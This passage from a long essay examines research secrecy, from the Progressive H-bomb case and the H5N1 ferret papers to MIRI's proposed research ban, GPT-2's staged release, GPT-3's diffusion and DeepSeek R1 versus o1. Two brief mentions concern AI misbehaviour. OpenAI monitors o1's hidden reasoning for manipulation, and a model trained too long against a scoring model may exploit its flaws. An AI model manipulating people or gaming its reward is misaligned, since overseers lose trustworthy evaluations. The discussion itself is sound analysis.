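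Kidder's main evidence was that in 1976 a Soviet physicist working on fusion energy had openly described a central principle of the hydrogen bomb to American scientists. After he left, Washington officials called laboratories and asked staff to keep the talk quiet. A trade magazine reported it anyway, and Japanese researchers cited it the following year. In 1977 a German physicist told Kidder that he had thought of using the same approach for fusion energy and knew it was classified.

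Livermore's classification officer had begun to doubt the policy by then. In a November 1977 letter to Washington, he wrote that German scientists seemed willing to keep their ideas to themselves for a while, but would publish once they had results. He warned that it might be unwise to wait for others to start discussing a concept before admitting that Americans knew about it. The German physicist had learned something from what the Americans would not discuss, as Flerov had when he noticed that American nuclear papers were missing.

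Bethe replied that the evidence was scattered, and that a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to combine two of the articles and see the connection with weapons. He added that the best scientists don't usually read very much. His strongest example was France, which he said had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, but took ten years after its first atomic bomb to get one. (It actually took about eight years, from 1960 to 1968.) He worried most about countries such as Argentina and South Africa, whose scientists might not find the main idea unless Morland served it to them "on a platter". He also argued that foreign spies would not have been allowed into the plants Morland had visited.

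Kidder answered that he and Bethe agreed on what each article contained but disagreed about how likely someone was to collect them all and draw the right conclusion. He also thought secrecy gave Americans "a false sense of security", because the real barrier to making nuclear weapons was the supply of nuclear material. He believed Morland's drawing was more likely to mislead a designer than to help one. Kidder later said that Bethe had conceded the point in the last letter, but this is Kidder's reading of a cryptic handwritten note.

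Kidder and Bethe were partly talking about different countries. Kidder's best evidence came from Germany and Japan. Bethe agreed that these two might well work out the principle but had decided not to build nuclear weapons. For Argentina and South Africa, Kidder had only the general argument that competent physicists read the same journals. An injunction might have delayed such countries a little, but they would first have needed an atomic bomb, and Morland's article did not help them make the material for one.

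The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged *The Progressive* to settle, told Warren that similar disputes might arise over other technologies. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, a laboratory technique for combining genetic material from different organisms.

### The bird-flu papers

A dispute of this kind arose in 2011 after two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, separately made forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the patients in confirmed cases, and the fear was that a form that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic. The American government had helped fund both projects.

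In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government on dual-use research, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce its recommendation. The journals were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

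Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September, so other virologists knew that the experiment had worked. The redaction could keep secret only the details needed to repeat it.

Supporters of redaction argued that few laboratories could do this work, and that even a delay was valuable when one accident or one malicious group might cause a pandemic. Opponents said that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that vaccine researchers could use them too. The public-health argument was weaker in practice because many countries with outbreaks analysed few samples or analysed them slowly.

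Opponents also argued that others would find the result anyway. Two groups had already found it at about the same time, using different methods. But both had pursued a question that American funding agencies wanted answered, so their success is weaker evidence of how soon an unfunded or hostile group would have found it. It also matters whether a third group would take six months or ten years, because a ten-year delay could be enough to develop better vaccines, even if rediscovery is certain in the long run.

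In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, which now looked less alarming, and officials had not found a workable way to share the redacted details with selected researchers. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the government had designed the March meeting to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

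Export law can delay a scientific paper even in a democracy with a free press, and it gave the Dutch government more power than the American board had. The government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* because doing so was an export of sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013, but an appeals court later set that judgment aside on procedural grounds.

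The American government also began to review risky work before it was submitted for publication. In March 2012 it told agencies to look for dangerous biological research among the projects they funded and to agree on precautions with the scientists. A review at that stage affects fewer people and can still change the experiment. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the authors, their colleagues, the editors and the referees all know the result.

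### The legal tools for AI

No American statute makes AI methods born secret. Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital" difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers, so a government that asked a court to stop an AI paper would lack its best argument unless Congress passed a new law. Warren added that he could have issued the injunction even without the Act, because the harm was likely to be direct, immediate and irreparable. The government would find it harder to show immediate harm from an AI method, since readers would still have to train a model and then do damage with it. But the readers of Morland's article would have had to build a weapons industry, and Warren called that harm immediate too. A judge who believed that an AI method could lead to human extinction might reach the same conclusion.

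Officials can't simply classify a private company's discovery either. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. The government could therefore keep a method secret if it paid for the research under a classified contract or took over the project. A company that funded its own research could usually publish.

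The government issued the orders against Davida and the Seattle engineers under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which takes effect when someone applies for a patent. An AI laboratory can publish a method without applying for a patent, and it has little reason to apply if it wants to keep the method secret.

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the American rules, an engineer in California can "export" a controlled method by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the next office. The government can therefore use the rules to restrict the sharing of secrets inside companies, where many researchers are foreign. But the rules exempt information that is published openly, so they are a poor means of stopping publication. The Justice Department doubted that applying export rules to cryptography papers was constitutional, which suggests the reason for such an exemption.

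The American government has tried to apply export controls to AI models as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration banned the export of unpublished model weights to American adversaries (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The ban covered finished models, which are files that customs law can more or less treat as products, but it did not stop researchers from publishing their methods. The other AI rules that Caputo surveyed in Europe, Britain and China relied mainly on evaluations, reports to regulators and limits based on computing power.

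### Proposals to restrict AI research

Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, think governments and AI developers may have to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets. In their 2025 research agenda, they ask what can be learned from the Manhattan Project, the born-secret rule, the Invention Secrecy Act, export controls and prior restraint. They also ask which secrets matter most, perhaps as measured by how much computing power each one saves.

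The agenda notes that AI companies are best placed to answer that last question, because they know the secrets, but that outsiders may be less biased. The 1980 cryptography panel had a similar difficulty. The agenda also asks how to limit the spread of a secret once it is out. The Progressive case suggests that this is hard, since each attempt to suppress a letter gave newspapers another reason to print it.

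MIRI's later proposal is far more drastic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban some research on AI methods, regardless of how the researchers intended to use or share the results. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but think that limits on training would fail without such a ban.

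Their reason is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100. Developers could then train it without even being monitored.

The same problem arises with small groups of computers. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for the chips the proposal uses as its standard, all 16 would need about five years to do 10^24 operations but only 18 days to do 10^22. If research on methods continued at the same pace, a limit that looks strict when countries sign the treaty would be nearly useless four years later.

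Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump might not give governments time to tighten the limits, as steady improvement would. Scher and colleagues also worry that a completely different approach to AI could need far less computing power.

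A ban on research deals with independent discovery more directly than a ban on publication, which leaves rival laboratories free to keep searching and find the method themselves. If every country stops the research, there may be nothing to keep secret. A research ban also interferes much more with science. Scher and his colleagues hope to spare work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but accept that the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers.

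Governments would enforce the ban with interviews, spies and whistleblowers. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which makes them easier to monitor. Their small number would matter less if AI systems became able to do the research themselves. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

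Insider disclosure would help enforce this treaty, although it undermines ordinary secrecy. A laboratory that secretly breached the treaty would have to worry that an employee might report it. It is hard to estimate how often employees would report breaches, particularly in a country that punished whistleblowers severely.

The transformer shows how hard it would be to decide which research to ban. Google's researchers presented it in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, the kind of specialised, useful application the treaty would be meant to protect. An official who reviewed that paper would have needed unusual foresight to see the transformer as a step towards much more general AI. Turner and the Berkeley physicists similarly missed the military importance of their own results in 1940.

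Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, sees some appeal in controlling breakthroughs, because it would let governments leave ordinary users of AI alone. But he thinks such controls are unlikely to last, and that their drawbacks probably outweigh their benefits. Governments would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, and researchers would face a heavy burden if they had to register every potential breakthrough. He adds that ideas leak quickly and that rivals can reproduce them from very little information. He would reserve classification for a few extremely dangerous areas.

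Caputo considers rules for an industry in which many companies compete, while the MIRI proposal assumes that the United States and China have agreed to stop and will put pressure on everyone else. Caputo's objection about speed is therefore strongest against one country acting alone. Scher and his colleagues agree, since they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Caputo's doubt about whether officials can recognise a dangerous idea applies equally with or without a treaty.

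Caputo suggests that intellectual property law might help instead, for instance through patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for the rights to an invention and can then decide who may use it. But a patent is normally public, so anyone willing to break the law could still read it and use the invention in private.

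## GPT-2 and GPT-3: withholding a model whose method was public

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. It declined to release the full version because people might misuse it, but published a paper on the method at the same time. It released the full model in November, more than two months after two students had published a copy. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could rent a computer and train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20. GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, prompted much of the present argument over withholding AI research, and they offer some of the few estimates of how much time withholding gains.

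### The staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the data, and released only a version about a twelfth of the size.

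OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce the model. It said its policy would limit how many groups might do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right, but expected that AI researchers would eventually need publication norms.

In May the company began calling its approach "staged release." It published smaller versions first and watched for harm before publishing larger ones.

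| 2019 | OpenAI | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Announces GPT-2; releases the version with 124 million parameters | |
| May | Releases 355 million | The developers of Grover, a similar model, keep back their largest version |
| June | | Connor Leahy announces a full-size copy, then decides not to publish it |
| August | Releases 774 million | NVIDIA trains a model with 8.3 billion; two Brown University students publish a full-size copy |
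| November | Releases 1.5 billion | |

By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had yet published a full-size copy. It had also arranged for four outside research organisations to study the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure connection. Nobody has reported a leak from any of them. By contrast, the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

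### Two attempts to copy it

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with transformers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google lent him specialised chips free through a programme for researchers. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

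Leahy's copy was the same size as GPT-2 but performed much worse. Researchers measure such models by perplexity, which is how unsure a model is of the next word. A score of 10 means it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Leahy reported in *Addendum* that GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one standard test and his model scored 109.5. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the small version OpenAI had already released.

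Leahy had guessed at several settings that he found unclear in OpenAI's paper, such as how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed during training. He also used a different training algorithm, because the original needed more memory than his chips had. He believed he had since found the faults and could easily fix them.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown with no experience of language models, did better. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and again Google provided the computers. The students and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They too were missing details, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions, but they could adapt Grover's code and keep most of its settings. Grover's developers had withheld their largest model out of caution, but the code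 they shared saved the students much of the work of building an equivalent.

Some details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2 are still unknown. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, trained small models that predicted text better than OpenAI's original of the same size but did worse on his test of following instructions. He suspected that OpenAI had used far more training data than the theoretically recommended amount.

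Withholding the data also led to a public substitute. The Brown students collected web pages themselves and released them as OpenWebText, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

### What the nine months bought

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of the delay. It let the company study each size of the model before releasing the next, and gave the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, but hardly any attempts to do it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of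 the announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean that OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the people it was worried about.

In a survey by Cornell, one of OpenAI's outside partners, readers rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

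OpenAI learned a good deal about GPT-2 in the nine months, but the delay produced no reliable way to stop its misuse. In August OpenAI thought that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose such a detector misjudges 5% of all texts, human or machine, and one text in a hundred is machine-written. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, along with 495 written by people.

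Many academics thought the delay pointless. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarized their reaction that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except publicity. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which can also be used to make fakes. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

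The press reported the full release on 5 November with some amusement, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI later partly agreed with the critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to become transformative in one sudden step.

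Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden leaps, and many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He feared that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying anything. The blogger Zvi likewise argued that people who remember only that OpenAI looked silly will respond too late when a model is dangerous (*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*).

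OpenAI did overestimate GPT-2. But Brundage's point is also right, because the company could not have been sure in February, and releasing the model in steps let it withhold the larger versions if it found serious misuse of a smaller one.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, used much the same design as GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI published most of the settings, kept the weights and training code private, and sold access over the internet. At the end of 2022, Ben Cottier published a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on how similar models had spread. He built a database of models, chose nine for detailed case studies and questioned some of the people involved. His figures for time saved are best guesses, with ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

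The South Korean company Naver announced a model comparable to GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI's paper. Outsiders could not get the weights of any such model until Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, about two years after the paper. Meta's project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, though it could use tools that did not exist in 2020. So most of the two years passed before any organisation with enough computers and skilled engineers decided to build a copy and share it. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power, followed by a shortage of expertise.

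| Information | Who would use it | Time saved by having it | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That GPT-3 existed and worked | DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, which OpenAI withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| The same code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
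| A large enough set of training text, ready to use | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

If these guesses are roughly right, the existence proof saved the strongest competitors more time than any technical detail saved the weaker ones. The evidence is thin, however, because Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from the effects of the excitement that followed or of news that insiders may have passed on earlier. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the lab had already begun building larger models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

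Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This is a weighted average of three very different estimates (about 25, 2 and 12 months), with the most weight on the lowest.

Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so by his estimate the published settings saved a copier about 8% of the computing bill, or $440,000 for a model of GPT-3's size. He thought companies published them anyway because it let other scientists check the results, and because good researchers prefer to work where they can publish.

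Open-source tools probably mattered more, though Cottier did not estimate their effect. OpenAI never released the software that had spread GPT-3's training over many chips, but engineers at NVIDIA wrote their own, Megatron-LM, and published it. At least four of the later projects used it, including Meta's and EleutherAI's. Gokaslan told Toby Shevlane, who wrote an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share risky work, that a high-school student could copy GPT-2 with this code and enough money. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it profits when more people train large models. A laboratory that keeps its training software secret can therefore still lose its advantage if a supplier has a commercial reason to publish an equivalent.

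OpenAI had assumed that the weights were the hardest part for a malicious user to recreate, and that its papers contained few new ideas. Some cautious researchers thought publishing the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than releasing the weights would have been, because it showed every competitor how much a model could gain from size alone. Whether they were right depends on whom OpenAI wanted to slow down. Withholding the weights may well have hindered spammers for a while, but DeepMind and Google did not need the weights, and the paper gave them a reason to spend more on their own models.

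Cottier gave a 70% chance that in every coming year the three leading developers would publish less, on average, than they did in 2022. This forecast has held up well so far, since OpenAI left details out of its GPT-4 report and DeepMind has embargoed papers. He also expected that, for at least five years, rivals would keep publishing models in reaction to this secrecy. DeepSeek and Alibaba have since published their models' weights and technical reports on their methods, but mostly not their training data. Meta has become much less open since it released OPT-175B.

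### Who gains from publication

Withholding an AI result is justified only if several conditions hold. The result must be capable of serious harm, and the people who would cause that harm must be unable to get the result elsewhere for a while. Someone must use that time to prepare a defence, and must be able to do so without general publication. The harm avoided must also outweigh what everyone else loses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that release can spread benefits widely, for instance to speakers of languages with too little text to train a model of their own.

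Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Computer-security researchers usually favour disclosing a software flaw, since its maker can then write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosure does little extra damage if attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and a lot of good if defenders can find and distribute a remedy quickly. The misuse of AI often has no such remedy, because a company can patch a million computers overnight but has no equally quick way to protect a million people from being misled by what they read. They concluded that AI researchers should not simply borrow the rule from software security.

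OpenAI's unreliable detector supports their view. However, Gokaslan and colleagues argued that the best tools for detecting machine-written text were themselves text generators, so defenders needed models like GPT-2. OpenAI gave the same reason for releasing the full version. Private access for selected researchers could meet some of this need, but the developer then chooses who gets it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose the researchers, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

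In a 2017 paper on openness in AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a longer period. He thought that openness about existing methods was probably good in the short run, because more people could benefit from them. He worried about the long run because he assumed that making a very powerful AI safe may take extra time at the end of development, and a developer needs a longer lead to take that time without being overtaken. A company six months ahead of its rivals can work on safety for four months and still finish first, while a company with a one-month lead can't. Openness shortens leads, so it makes developers more likely to skip precautions.

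This argument fails if the leader would not use its lead to work on safety. Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise a powerful technology, which Bostrom counted as a benefit. He was uncertain whether openness was good overall, but more confident that developers should be open about their safety methods and goals.

MIRI went further in November 2018, announcing that its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI feared that a better understanding of AI could also help people build dangerous systems, and it wanted its researchers to think freely, without worrying whether each new idea would be safe to share.

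The policy avoids the mistake the Berkeley physicists made in 1940, when they published a step towards plutonium because they did not see what it meant. But it also makes the research hard for outsiders to check or improve. At the end of 2020 MIRI said the research had made limited progress. Since so little of it is public, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the secrecy protected anything dangerous.

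### When sharing changes who wins

Philosophers of science have used formal models to explain why scientists share so much. In one, several groups race to make a discovery, and the first gets all the credit. If group i makes the discovery at a constant rate λᵢ, and the groups' rates sum to Λ, then the average wait for the discovery is 1/Λ, and group i has a probability of λᵢ/Λ of being first.

If three laboratories have discovery rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a year, the average wait for the result is one year, and their chances of being first are 50%, 30% and 20%. If they share everything they know and this doubles all three rates, they all get the result sooner, after six months on average, and each has the same chance of being first as before.

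The outcome changes if sharing helps some laboratories more than others. Suppose the leader has nothing to learn from the other two, but its knowledge raises each of their rates to 0.5, the same as its own. The average wait is then eight months, and the leader's chance of winning drops from 50% to 33%. The leader therefore has a reason to keep its knowledge secret, which gives the others less reason to share theirs.

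The model predicts that AI companies will share safety research, because it probably has little effect on who wins, and hide their methods. Some companies do this, and it was Anthropic's stated policy by 2024. In a related model, scientists earn credit for each stage of a long project, so they publish each stage as soon as they can. An AI company earns most of its money from the finished product, so it has less to gain from publishing the early stages.

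People who want a discovery soon can use the equal case to argue for openness, but for people who fear the discovery it is an argument against openness, because sharing makes the discovery come sooner without making a careful laboratory any more likely to make it first.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each publish a result, the least cautious of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that five careful, well-meaning groups have it. Each decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty groups it is 88%. The usual advice is for each group to find out what the others think, and to withhold the model if most of them would.

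*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 blog post, presents Leahy's decision as an escape from the curse. He disagreed with OpenAI, but instead of releasing his model he published a long essay explaining his reasons and asked people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued that the decision was about more than GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers should already be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments, but he did not release the model.

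One commenter pointed out that Leahy gave up very little by withholding his copy, because it was too weak to matter, and suspected that he had enjoyed the attention from important people. Leahy had also written that perhaps a majority of those who replied to him supported publication, so he might have released the model if he had counted their votes. The other groups that could have published a copy were a better guide than these replies, and at that point none of them had published one.

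The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that publication is harmful. If publication would do good, having several groups able to publish protects against one group's excessive caution. OpenAI's critics in February 2019 thought releasing GPT-2 would do good, so by their standards the Brown students corrected OpenAI's error.

### "Someone else will publish it"

The students defended their release by saying that their work was not unique and that many other people could do the same. But even if others will eventually produce the same result, withholding it can delay when it comes out. In the earlier example of five rivals, each with a 20% chance per year of finding the method, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one finds it within five years, but a group that stays silent still gains a median of seven and a half months.

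GPT-2 fits these invented numbers fairly well. A full-size copy of similar quality appeared about six months after the announcement. A comparable copy of GPT-3 took about two years, although other companies could learn roughly what to do from its paper.

The students also assumed too quickly that other groups would publish a model like GPT-2 because they could. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, but all had kept their full-size models private. If several groups each publish because they expect the others to, the prediction comes true only because they all believed it. Their argument is much stronger once an equivalent model is public, and by November OpenAI could have gained very little by withholding its own.

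Even a real delay is useless if it ends before the danger begins. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release and later joined Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024 and compared forecasting harm to trading on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by being wrong about when. In 2019 the people who talked about misusing GPT-2 lacked the skill to do much with it, so keeping it from them for nine months prevented little. OpenAI might have gained more by delaying the GPT-3 paper, if Cottier is right that news of the model brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months.

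## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI named the kind of training it had used but kept the details and nearly all of the model's reasoning secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests, and published its weights and a detailed account of its training. By comparison, outsiders had waited about two years for the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3. OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although one of OpenAI's research leaders said that DeepSeek had found some of the main ideas independently.

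### What OpenAI announced

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company used this method at large scale to train o1's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the first one failed. Its results kept improving with more training and with more time to think about each question.

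OpenAI tested o1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of fifteen problems for strong high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

The announcement did not give the model's size, the training questions or the way OpenAI scored the attempts. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Another was safety. OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating someone, so it avoided training the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want customers to see the unpolished version. It did publish a few examples, so competitors could see what successful reasoning looked like.

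*o1 a technical primer* says that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked, but it cites the researcher Sasha Rush's observation that the announcement let people reconstruct quite a lot. The basic idea was already public. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison traced it to a May 2022 paper, which found that models do better when a user tells them to think step by step.

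Some of the news had leaked before the announcement. From late 2023, press reports described a secret reasoning project at OpenAI, first called Q* and later Strawberry. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* identifies Strawberry as o1 and says that many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. For those laboratories, the rumours mainly confirmed that a competitor was making progress on a problem they already cared about.

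### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers turned V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model the company had trained to predict text, into a first reasoning model, R1-Zero. They gave the model questions and told it to write its reasoning between two markers, followed by its answer. They collected 16 attempts at each question.

A program then scored every attempt. In mathematics, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the researchers could run the model's code on test cases. The model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning between the markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

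The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward r gets an "advantage" A:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a mathematics problem are right, and leave aside the reward for using the markers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The researchers therefore needed questions the model could already solve some of the time.

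Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although the researchers had given it no examples of reasoning to imitate.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first trained it on several thousand readable examples, which human annotators and another model had adapted from R1-Zero's correct attempts. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote many answers, and DeepSeek selected the best and added ordinary writing tasks, for a total of about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek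 trained the model on these and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

In that last round, other models scored R1's answers for helpfulness and safety, which can't be checked against an answer key. DeepSeek used these scores for only 400 steps. With longer training, a model can learn to get high scores for worse answers by exploiting flaws in the scoring model.

The table compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's figures from official reports because o1 was hard to access in mainland China.

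| Test | o1 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 2061 | rating of 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

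R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek had both scores. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives the same count. R1 was furthest behind on obscure facts, where long reasoning is little help to a model that never learned the fact. On the 2025 AIME, it solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12 for o1. That test was written after R1's training, so having seen the questions does not fully explain its mathematics scores.

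The same month, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. The paper's title, *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs* (cited in *Beyond Model Scaling*, 2026), shows that Moonshot had pursued the same line of research.

### Independent discovery or a useful hint?

After R1 came out, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said publicly that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is credible because he knew how OpenAI had built o1 and had little reason to flatter a competitor. But he credited DeepSeek with only some of the ideas, and by then DeepSeek had been able to study OpenAI's announcement for four months.

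Parts of the method are older than o1. Researchers trained models on the models' own successful reasoning in 2022, and DeepSeek published GRPO in a paper on mathematics in early 2024. DeepSeek was therefore already working on related methods when OpenAI announced o1.

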